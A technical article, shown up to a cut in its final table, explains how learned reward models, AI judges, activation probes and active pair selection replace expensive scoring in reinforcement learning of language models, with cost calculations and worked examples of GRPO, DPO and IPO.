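# Amortised reward and preference prediction in reinforcement learning of language models

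## Why scoring responses is expensive and what a learned predictor replaces

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an update makes highly rated actions more likely. For a language model, the action is a response to a prompt. Researchers call the model the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and they call each sampled response a rollout. Developers use this training after a model has learned to predict text, to improve its reasoning, its accuracy in fields such as medicine and law, or how it interacts with users.

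Every rollout needs a score. For arithmetic, a short program can compare the answer with the known one at almost no cost. A medical explanation has no single known answer to compare against, and the scores people trust most for it come from experts or from the strongest commercial models working through long lists of criteria. Such a source is the expensive evaluator, which a developer would use for every rollout if cost did not matter. An amortised predictor is a function that the developer trains on a limited set of the expensive evaluator's outputs and then uses in its place.

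### One training step

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small open-weight models from the Qwen3 family on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which every prompt has its own grading criteria. In each training step, the policy writes eight responses to each of 120 prompts, and a grader scores all 960. The algorithm then compares each score with the others for the same prompt and updates the policy. A hundred steps require scores for 96,000 responses. With an average of 11.6 criteria per prompt, that takes about 1.1 million separate verdicts. Verdicts from earlier steps can't be reused because the updated policy writes different responses.

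The comparison within one prompt gives the algorithm its name, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a group of responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size. Take four responses to one prompt, with invented scores, and then let the scorer mistake the worst of them for one of the best:

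| Response | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0.9 | +1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.9 | +1.00 |

With correct rewards, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the update favours A, discourages D and leaves B and C alone. The single error on D changes the advantages of the whole group, so the update now pushes B and C down even though their own scores were right. Adding 0.1 to all four scores would not change the advantages, because the mean would also rise by 0.1, and neither would halving every score. A predictor can therefore be wrong about absolute scores and still train the policy correctly, provided it gets the relative spacing of the responses within a group right.

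The update works token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the objective in which the algorithm divides the new policy's probability for a token by the old policy's and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. The algorithm clips the ratio to a band around 1, which limits how much one step can change the policy. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a score for the whole response doesn't show which sentence earned it.

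Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, compares rewards with the predictions of a critic, a network that learns to predict the final reward from the part of a response written so far. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. According to *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), this reduces variance and engineering complexity.

### Where the scores come from

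The oldest learned source of scores for language models is the reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number. Developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small linear layer that turns its last internal state into a score. They rarely have numerical scores to train it on, so they use comparisons in which a person picked one of two responses.

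The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the labelled pairs,

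loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response))

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, which also produces a larger correction. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. This does not matter in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant.

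A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses. It may return a score, say from 0 to 9, or pick the better of two responses. Many recent systems give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for the specific prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct diagnosis and 3 for naming the warning signs, and subtracts 2 for recommending a dangerous drug. A response that gives the correct diagnosis but omits the warning signs and recommends the drug earns (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375.

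A verifier is anything that decides whether an answer is correct or a criterion is met. It can be a program that runs unit tests on code or, in Plesner and colleagues' usage, a language model that grades medical advice. A critic predicts a score while the response is still incomplete. It usually supplies the baseline in PPO, but *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a method that uses a frozen critic as the reward.

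### Buying labels once

The term amortisation comes from the study of optimisation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) applies it to settings in which a system repeatedly has to solve similar instances of one problem, and a learned model uses the structure they share to predict the solutions instead of solving each instance from scratch. In reinforcement learning of language models, the repeated problem is finding the score that an expensive evaluator would give a response. A developer pays for the evaluator's scores on m responses, fits a function to them, and then applies the function to N other responses that the evaluator does not score. This is amortisation because the function's parameters are learned from the evaluator's own outputs, and the expense of obtaining those outputs is spread over many later uses.

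*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of replacing an expensive evaluator with a learned predictor. The evaluator is GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, which marks each criterion of a rubric as met or not met. The researchers paid about $2.43 for 3,766 such labels on 500 responses. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels. The probe stayed fixed while it supplied the rewards for a whole GRPO run.

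The modern use of a learned predictor in place of human scoring goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They worked with Atari games and simulated robots, where an agent needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they judged it impractical for a person to reward all of it. Instead, they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward predictor to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning rewards from human judgments from 2009 onwards, and present their own contribution as scaling it up to deep networks and much more complex behaviour.

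Some other ways of saving money resemble amortisation but are different from it. The simplest is to switch to a cheaper judge. A developer who replaces an expensive commercial model with a small open-weight one has not bought labels from the commercial model or trained a predictor on them, so any agreement between the two models is a by-product of how their makers trained them.

Prompt caching lowers the cost of scoring, but the same evaluator still produces every verdict. Plesner and colleagues arrange their grading prompt so that a provider can process the instructions and the conversation once and reuse that work for several groups of criteria. Storing old verdicts would help only if the policy wrote exactly the same response twice.

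Amortisation also does not cover methods without an explicit reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the preference pairs and has no separate scoring function to apply to fresh rollouts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) class it as a one-stage method in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book.

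### When the purchase pays for itself

Let c_exp be the price of one score from the expensive evaluator and c_cheap the running cost of one prediction. Scoring N rollouts with the evaluator costs N·c_exp. Scoring them with a predictor costs N·c_cheap, plus m·c_exp for the labels, plus a training cost T. The predictor saves money when

N(c_exp − c_cheap) > m·c_exp + T

If predictions cost almost nothing, the condition simplifies to N > m + T/c_exp. The predictor then saves money only if the developer uses it more times than the number of labels it took to build, plus the number of labels the training cost would have bought. For the probe of Xie and colleagues, the evaluator's price works out at about half a cent per response. Ignoring the cost of fitting and running the probe, the savings covered the cost of the labels after 500 rollouts.

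Plesner and colleagues measured the cost of grading on a sample of HealthBench tasks. Their strong graders check one criterion per call and reason at medium length, while the cheap ones check up to three and reason briefly. Multiplying their prices by 96,000 rollouts gives the last column.

| Grader | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Price per 1,000 tasks | 96,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
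| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 | about $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 17,093 | $99.70 | about $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,498 | $0.77 | about $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,514 | $0.45 | about $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | 4.3 | 6,157 | $0.08 | about $8 |

Opus costs 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B but uses only about 3.9 times as many tokens. When both models grade three criteria per call with brief reasoning, the token ratio falls to 1.44. Most of the cost gap therefore comes from the price per token, which depends on the provider and can change quickly. The Gemma figure is also based on a list price, because the provider did not report a cost. Machine time is a more stable measure. When run on the developer's own hardware, Gemma 4 26B needs roughly 14 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, to grade all 96,000 rollouts.

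Gemma in this table is a cheaper judge, not a trained predictor. Plesner and colleagues used it without further training, so m and T are both zero and the condition holds trivially. The $12,800 is a projection, because the strong graders were too expensive to use for training a policy.

Suppose a real predictor costs as much to run as Gemma. The developer buys Opus grades for 5,000 responses, which costs $666, and spends another $200 on training. (The 5,000 and the $200 are made up for the example.) Using the predictor instead of Opus then saves about 13 cents per rollout, so the developer recovers the $866 after about 6,500 rollouts, during the seventh of 100 steps. By the end of the run, the developer has spent nearly $11,900 less than grading every rollout with Opus would have cost.

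Besides Opus and a trained predictor, a developer can use Gemma, which costs $43 for the entire run. If the developer is satisfied with Gemma's judgements, there is almost no scoring cost left to amortise. A predictor that cost $866 to build would be worth it only if it were more accurate than the best cheap judge, by enough to produce a visibly better policy. The formula leaves out this comparison, which is the one that matters in any field where cheap judges are decent.

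The formula also assumes that the responses to be labelled already exist. If the developer has to generate them, each label also requires a rollout. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of agents that write code over many steps, calculates the one-time cost of a reward model as the cost of the rollouts plus the cost of training on them for each pass through the data. The extra term hardly matters for a short answer, but it can matter for a coding agent, which may take many actions before there is anything to grade.

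### Four premises

The case for amortisation rests on four claims:

1. Scoring is a large share of the cost of training.
2. A function fitted to few labels can predict the scores.
3. Training tolerates the errors that remain.
4. The predictor stays accurate as the policy changes.

The break-even condition depends only on the share of cost and the number of labels, so a predictor can satisfy it easily and still train a bad model.

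Scoring's share of training time depends heavily on what does the scoring. In ordinary training on human preferences, where a reward model reads each response once, the share is small. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) cites a measurement in which generating responses took more than 85 per cent of each step's time and the training update roughly 10 per cent, leaving about 5 per cent for everything else, including scoring, which was not measured separately. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also treats generation as the main burden in training for reasoning, and notes that its share varies with group size and the resources needed to evaluate rewards, among other things.

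Scoring with rubrics can take longer than the rest of training. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) graded 256 rollouts per step on medical prompts, using a separate GPT-5.5 call for each criterion. Each step needed about 7,700 calls and 11 million input tokens. Judging took a median of 1,451 seconds of a 2,274-second GRPO step, or 64 per cent. They sent only eight calls at a time, so a developer who could send more at once would wait less but pay the same. Judging also took up most of a 26-hour run in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), which used a separate call for each criterion too.

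A judge that runs on the developer's own hardware uses processor time instead of incurring API fees. Liu and colleagues used four nodes of eight processors to train the policy and another four for judges that reason at length before giving a mark. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) reports that training took 264 GPU-hours, about $216, with a judge of 72 billion parameters, and 104 GPU-hours, about $85, with a reward that measured how similar the answer was to a reference text. The increase was smaller in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), where a judge lengthened training from 8.8 hours to 11.7. The judge also occupied a fifth processor, so total GPU-hours rose by about two thirds. Scoring is thus a large expense when a big model grades many criteria or reasons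 before it grades. It is a minor one when a program or a small reward model does the scoring, and the developer then has no need to amortise it.

The minimum number of labels needed is less settled. Christiano and colleagues needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, and Xie and colleagues' probe needed a few thousand verdicts on a single kind of science question. Liu and colleagues fitted their judges to about 164,000 examples graded by a larger model, covering a wide mix of instructions. The number grows with the range of prompts and with how much of the evaluator's judgment the predictor has to learn from scratch, but these three studies differ in too many ways to support a general rule.

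The average size of the remaining errors is a poor guide to their effect on training, as the four-response example shows. An error that shifts every score equally leaves the update unchanged, but an error in one response's score can reverse the update for others in the group. Plesner and colleagues found that policies trained on cheap graders' verdicts often performed close to the best they obtained. This is encouraging, although their graders were not fitted to anyone's labels.

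Taken at face value, accuracy under a changing policy seems to me the weakest of the four claims. The m labelled responses come from a policy at one moment, and training then shifts the policy towards responses that the predictor scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake. Christiano and colleagues saw this in 2017 and kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. Each round of fresh labels adds the cost on the right-hand side of the break-even condition again. At the Opus prices above, the hypothetical $866 predictor could go through fourteen complete rounds of labelling and training before it cost more than grading every rollout with Opus.

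## Predicting which of two responses people would prefer

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, and each human comparison takes someone's time. A developer can reduce the number of human comparisons needed by having a language model compare responses, by extending a few hundred human labels to tens of thousands of pairs, or by choosing the pairs most worth labelling.

### A language model as the annotator

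*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy trained on a model's preferences performs as well as one trained on people's preferences. An earlier project, Constitutional AI, had mixed the two kinds of label without comparing them.

Their prompt contains instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and it ends with "Preferred Response=". The model does not have to write a verdict. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, so Lee and colleagues read off the log-probabilities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one:

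P(response 1 preferred) = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂) = σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log-probabilities in place of hidden scores. The answer can change with the order of the candidates, especially in small models, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If summary A comes first and the log-probabilities are −0.4 for "1" and −1.6 for "2", A's preference probability is 0.77. If A comes second and the log-probabilities are −0.7 and −0.9, it is 0.45. The average, 0.61, becomes the label, and a reward model fits it best by scoring A about 0.45 points above the other summary.

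People compared two policies, one trained on AI labels and one on human labels, with a baseline that had only supervised training. They preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to the baseline's 71 per cent of the time, and the human-label policy's 73 per cent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. Neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant. Raters judged 88 per cent of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, compared with 76 per cent of the human-label policy's. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

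The large version of Google's PaLM 2, used as the labeller, agreed with human choices on 78 per cent of summary pairs. The researchers compared this with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement between people. The comparison favours the model, because they kept only the pairs on which the human annotator was confident. Agreement fell to 63 per cent with the smallest PaLM 2, yet the policy trained on that model's labels still beat the baseline 68 per cent of the time.

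One experiment by Lee and colleagues counts against amortisation. They dropped the reward model and had the small PaLM 2 score every rollout from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 per cent of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small PaLM 2's labels. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned the labels imperfectly and then became less accurate as the policy changed.

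AI labels have since become common. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists several open models, including Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, whose developers used preference data judged by a model. It is harder to tell whether newer judges also match people better. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), five models labelled pairs from three public datasets. The largest, Qwen 3 14B, agreed with the existing labels on 90 per cent of pairs in Nectar and 71 per cent in UltraFeedback. Language models had labelled both datasets, so some of that agreement is between one model and another. On HH-RLHF, where people chose the more helpful or the more harmless reply, the same judge agreed with the labels on 47 per cent of pairs, slightly below chance.

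Lack of ability probably doesn't explain that last figure, since PaLM 2 had reached 69 per cent on the helpful part of the same collection and 72 per cent on the harmless part when given separate instructions for each. Helpfulness and harmlessness often favour opposite replies, so a judge with a single rubric could lose as much accuracy on one part as it gains on the other.

### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

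Galatolo and Beloucif wanted a method for groups whose preferences a standard judge gets wrong and who can't supply labels in bulk. Their method, label propagation, has four steps:

1. People label 500 pairs of responses.
2. The developer runs a language model over each response and records its internal activations at the last token, in the layers just past the middle. A linear probe (the next section explains how probes work) learns to give preferred responses a probability near 1 and rejected ones a probability near 0.
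3. The probe scores both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs. The higher score marks the preferred response.
4. The developer trains the policy on these pairs with DPO or a similar method.

Fitting the probe takes under a minute on one processor. Labelling the large set as a separate step adds about 70 per cent to training time, though a developer could avoid this by reading the activations during training. The pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the probe never has to score responses from a policy that has changed.

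The labels that probes produce are rough, matching the existing label on 58 to 62 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs, 60 to 63 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs and 75 to 80 per cent of Nectar pairs. At 60 per cent agreement, 20,000 of 50,000 labels contradict the original ones. Discarding the pairs on which the probe was least confident barely helped. Where a model can already judge well, it does better than a probe on its own activations. For example, Gemma 3 4B scored 85 per cent on Nectar as a judge and 78 per cent through a probe. On HH-RLHF, the probe did better, scoring 58 per cent against 51 for the judge.

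A large set of rough labels can be better than a small set of good ones. On HH-RLHF with DPO, the policy trained on the probe's labels beat a policy trained directly on the same 500 human labels for four of five models. The probe still won for four of five when the direct method got 1,000 labels, but lost for all five when it got 2,500. The probe therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by a factor of somewhere between two and five. Galatolo and Beloucif also describe their method as needing 100 times fewer annotations, based on a comparison with policies trained on all 50,000 original labels. The outcome of that comparison depends on the training method.

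The table shows how often a policy trained on probe labels won more comparisons than it lost, ignoring ties, across three datasets and five models. Qwen 2.5 14B was the judge. CPO and KTO are two other methods related to DPO. The comparison with the starting model covers only HH-RLHF.

| Training method | Against original labels | Against random labels | Against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
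| DPO | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 5 of 5 |
| IPO | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| CPO | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 2 of 5 |
| KTO | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 5 |

DPO always did worse with the probe's labels than with the original labels. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) did better with the probe's labels in just over half the settings, and Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO is robust to wrong labels.

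### Why DPO and IPO react differently to wrong labels

Both methods compare the policy with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For one labelled pair, let h measure how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one:

h = log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives to a response, and π_ref is the frozen copy's. The losses are

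DPO loss = −log σ(βh)

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where β is a constant that Galatolo and Beloucif set to 0.1. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so however far apart the two responses already are, training still gains a little by separating them further. The IPO loss reaches zero at h = 5 and rises again beyond that.

If the labels favour the same kind of response in a share p of a large set of similar pairs, the DPO loss is smallest at h = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)) and the IPO loss is smallest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β).

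| Share of labels that agree | Best h for DPO | Best h for IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Contradictory labels limit how far h grows under both DPO and IPO, but when labels are consistent, only IPO limits it. A probe's mistakes are likely to be consistent because it applies one fixed rule. If it mislabels one blunt answer, it will probably mislabel most blunt answers, leaving few correct labels on similar pairs to pull h back. Human mistakes are more scattered. This difference would explain why DPO copes with the noisy human labels in HH-RLHF but does worse with the probe's labels.

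Label smoothing also caps h in DPO, even when all the labels agree, because it treats every label as wrong with a fixed probability. On the smallest model, a smoothing value of 0.4 cut DPO's losses against the original labels from 63 to 33 per cent of comparisons. Its wins rose only from 17 to 25 per cent, and more ties accounted for the rest of the drop in losses.

The random-label results make the case for IPO much weaker. Coin-flip labels contradict each other, so the best h is zero and the policy should end up close to where it started. IPO with probe labels lost to IPO with random labels in 12 of 15 settings, including all ten on Nectar and UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, the two models that lost to random labels also lost to their own starting point, so training on the probe's labels seems to have made them worse. Where probe labels beat the original labels under IPO, the main reason may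 be that IPO did badly with the original labels. Galatolo and Beloucif used one learning rate and one β for every method, which may not have suited IPO.

The check with human raters was too small to settle this, with four people comparing 250 pairs in all. For Llama 3.2 3B with IPO, they preferred the probe-labelled policy to the original-label one 76 per cent of the time, but that figure could come from as few as 21 comparisons. The automated judge favoured the original-label policy for the same model, by 45 per cent to 34. DPO's deficit is better supported because it appeared in both the human and automated comparisons.

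### Choosing which pairs to label

ActiveUltraFeedback reduces the number of preference labels needed by selecting which pairs of answers to label. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models write an answer. An ensemble of small networks predicts a reward for every answer, and the spread of the networks' predictions is used to measure uncertainty. A selection rule picks two answers, a judge chooses the better one, and the ensemble trains on the judge's choices before the next batch of prompts.

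Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection rules on the same prompts. They trained a policy with DPO on each resulting dataset and averaged its scores on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat quality. They also trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. The last two columns show the gain over the untrained base model, which scored 0.506 and 0.290.

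| Rule | Pair it selects | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers, and one of the others | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all thirty | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
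| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its closest rival | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | A likely winner and a likely loser | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The widest gap the predictions allow | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to pair answers that differ clearly in quality. DRTS draws two random samples from the predicted rewards, then pairs the best answer in one with the worst in the other. DeltaUCB scores one answer at the top of its uncertainty range and the other at the bottom, and selects the pair with the largest difference. The three rules above them in the table come from research on finding the best option through repeated comparisons. Two of those, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, tend to pair two good answers, which gives DPO little to learn from.

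With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the three older rules. The claim that the new rules need one sixth of the data comes from this comparison. It holds against those baselines, but DeltaQwen scored higher than either new rule under DPO and needed no labels, because it assumes that the model with 32 billion parameters gives a better response than the one with 0.6 billion. Melikidze and colleagues reply that DeltaQwen's lead comes mostly from the chat benchmark, that its scores drop sharply when IPO or SimPO replaces DPO, and that it produces a poor reward model. Their results support all three points. Still, a developer who only wants to run DPO on everyday prompts could skip the labelling.

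Active selection also saves less for an amortised predictor. The reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection. The labels came from a large language model that rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, so the experiment does not measure how much human effort the selection rules would save. The method also requires generating 300,000 answers for 10,000 prompts, which makes sense only when labelling text costs far more than generating it.

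Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite rule. They want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and more labels for a pair with an obvious winner don't help with that. Their greedy method subtracts the size of each pair's estimated reward gap from the uncertainty in that estimate, then requests a label for the pair with the highest score. If one pair has an estimated gap of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.2 ± 0.8, they score −1 and 0.6, so the method picks the second pair, whose winner is still unclear. DeltaUCB would pick the first because its gap could be as large as 5.

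They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap ε, a rule that reduces uncertainty everywhere needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) likewise found that choosing pairs with a predicted preference near 50 per cent beat random pairing on small and medium budgets. They tested this in a simulation of 100 artificial items, without a language model.

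The two recommendations suit different purposes. DPO learns from each pair once, so it benefits from pairs with wide gaps, whose labels are almost certainly right. A reward model for GRPO has to rank several answers from a single policy, which usually differ far less than the answers of a large and a tiny model, so it needs some training on close pairs. DeltaQwen's poor reward model is consistent with this. But DeltaUCB produced the best reward model in the table, so a reward model can evidently also learn finer distinctions from wide-gap pairs chosen from a varied pool. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the policy trained on it.

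### When annotators disagree

All of these methods estimate a preference as a single quantity. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a collection of feedback from people in many countries. One model named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa. The annotator chose the second answer, as most people would, because the first was out of date.

Other questions have no such underlying fact. Suppose someone asks whether to move out against their parents' wishes, and answer A encourages independence while answer B suggests a compromise. Sixty of 100 annotators come from a group in which 90 per cent choose A, and the other 40 from a group in which 15 per cent do. Overall, 60 per cent choose A, so the Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.41 points higher than B. It would give the same difference if all 100 annotators leaned slightly towards A. A policy trained on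 these scores learns to give answer A to everyone, including the second group, 85 per cent of whom rejected it.

More labels only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise. Zhao and Jun's rule would request many labels for this pair, because it needs more as the gap shrinks, but would establish only which response most people prefer. DRTS and DeltaUCB would tend to skip the pair, so the predictor would learn little about contested questions. A judge's probability doesn't measure the split either. The 0.61 in the summary example came from a model that changed its answer when the order changed, and was unrelated to how many people prefer A.

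Disagreement also affects what counts as an accurate predictor. Galatolo and Beloucif compare their probe's 58 to 62 per cent on HH-RLHF with an annotator agreement rate of about 63 per cent, and take the probe to be near the ceiling, but the ceiling may be higher. If a majority share q of people prefer one response, two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a predictor that always names the majority's choice matches a random person with probability q, which is never lower. If every pair had the same split, an agreement rate of 63 per cent would imply a ceiling of about 75 per cent. If people agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling would be 63 per cent. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth, but could find out by having several annotators judge the same pairs.

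One remedy is to fit a separate predictor for each group. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 PRISM labels from people in Africa aged 18 to 24, then used it to label about 27,000 pairs from the whole collection. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on all the labels this group had given, and measured how closely each policy's answers resembled the ones the group had preferred. The probe-trained policy came closer in six of eight settings, and both exceptions used DPO. However, nobody from the group rated the new answers, and resemblance to a preferred answer is only weak evidence that people would prefer them. People within the group also disagree with each other, and averaging their preferences hides this too.

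### What AI labels can show about people

A predictor trained on a judge's labels learns that judge's preferences. If it reproduces 95 per cent of the verdicts of a judge that agrees with people 70 per cent of the time, the predictor could agree with people anywhere from 65 to 75 per cent of the time. Testing it against the judge's labels cannot narrow that range.

The best answer to doubts about AI labels comes from Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which people liked the final policy trained on AI labels about as much as the one trained on human labels. This result doesn't depend on the AI labelling any particular pair correctly. The experiment covers summaries and short dialogues with models from 2023. It reports averages, so it can't show whether the two policies pleased the same people. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law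 and employment.

Defenders of AI labels also argue that, because people are inconsistent, a judge that agrees with a person as often as another person does should be good enough. This holds if the judge's errors are as scattered as human errors. But if they follow a pattern, such as favouring the first response, collecting more labels from the judge repeats the bias, while the errors of many human annotators partly cancel.

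Galatolo and Beloucif found that, in the PRISM data, a pretrained model's activations separated the responses a group preferred from those it rejected, but this separation shrank or disappeared after standard preference training. They infer that models aligned to one population's tastes make poor judges for another's, and suggest using a few labels from the people concerned to read their preferences from the activations. They acknowledge a tension with their own main experiments, which rely on a language model to decide which policy is better.

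Checking a predictor against people takes far fewer human labels than training it. With 500 fresh labels, a developer can estimate how often a predictor agrees with people to within about four percentage points. For a subgroup that supplied 50 of those labels, the margin is about 13 points, which is too wide to tell a good predictor for that group from a mediocre one.

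## Predicting the score of a finished response

A judge that scores responses one at a time reads each response once, while a judge that can only compare them has to work through 28 pairs to rank a group of eight. If the scoring judge marks a rubric, it also records which criteria each response met. Xie and colleagues asked how small a model can be and still mark rubrics well enough to train a policy. Their judges take a question q, a response y and a single criterion c_j, and predict whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met.

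### Three ways to get a verdict from a small model

The obvious way to get a model to predict a response's score is to ask for it. The prompt contains the question, the response, the criterion and an instruction to write 1 or 0 without an explanation. A program reads the digit and counts output in any other format as invalid.

A developer can also skip the writing and use the method that Lee and colleagues applied to the tokens "1" and "2". For "Yes" and "No", the log-probability margin and the resulting probability are

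Δ_j = log P(Yes | q, y, c_j) − log P(No | q, y, c_j)

p_j = σ(Δ_j)

A probe ignores the model's answer altogether. The developer runs the frozen model over the prompt, stops at the last token and takes the vector of activations h at one chosen layer. A linear classifier turns this vector into a probability:

p_j = σ(w·h + b)

Only w and b change in training. For each label z_j, which is 1 if GPT-4o judged the criterion met and 0 if it did not, training reduces the cross-entropy

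loss = −z_j log p_j − (1 − z_j) log(1 − p_j)

A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the criterion was met and 2.30 if it wasn't. A second set of labelled questions is used to choose which layer to read and the cut-off between yes and no.

The probe and the Yes/No margin are both linear functions of the model's activations. The margin measures the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", which the model computes from its final internal state along a direction set by pretraining. The probe learns its direction from GPT-4o's labels instead, and it can use an earlier layer.

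Whichever method supplies the p_j, the reward is their weighted average:

R(q, y) = Σ_j |w_j| p_j / Σ_j |w_j|

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j in the rubric. Xie and colleagues reverse criteria with negative weights, so "recommends a dangerous drug" becomes "avoids recommending a dangerous drug". On the earlier medical rubric, with weights of 5, 3 and −2, the response that scored 0.375 under the usual formula scores 5/10, or 0.5, because it meets only the first criterion after this change. For any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a fixed shift and scaling, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either.

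### How well the verdicts match GPT-4o's

Xie and colleagues built a test set, RaR-Science-Static, from 1,500 science questions. Each question has 6 to 11 criteria and two answers, one from the original dataset and one written by Qwen3-4B. They measured agreement by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages this with the same calculation for "not met", so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most criteria are met.

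| Qwen3 model | Written verdict | Yes/No margin | Probe | Written verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 |
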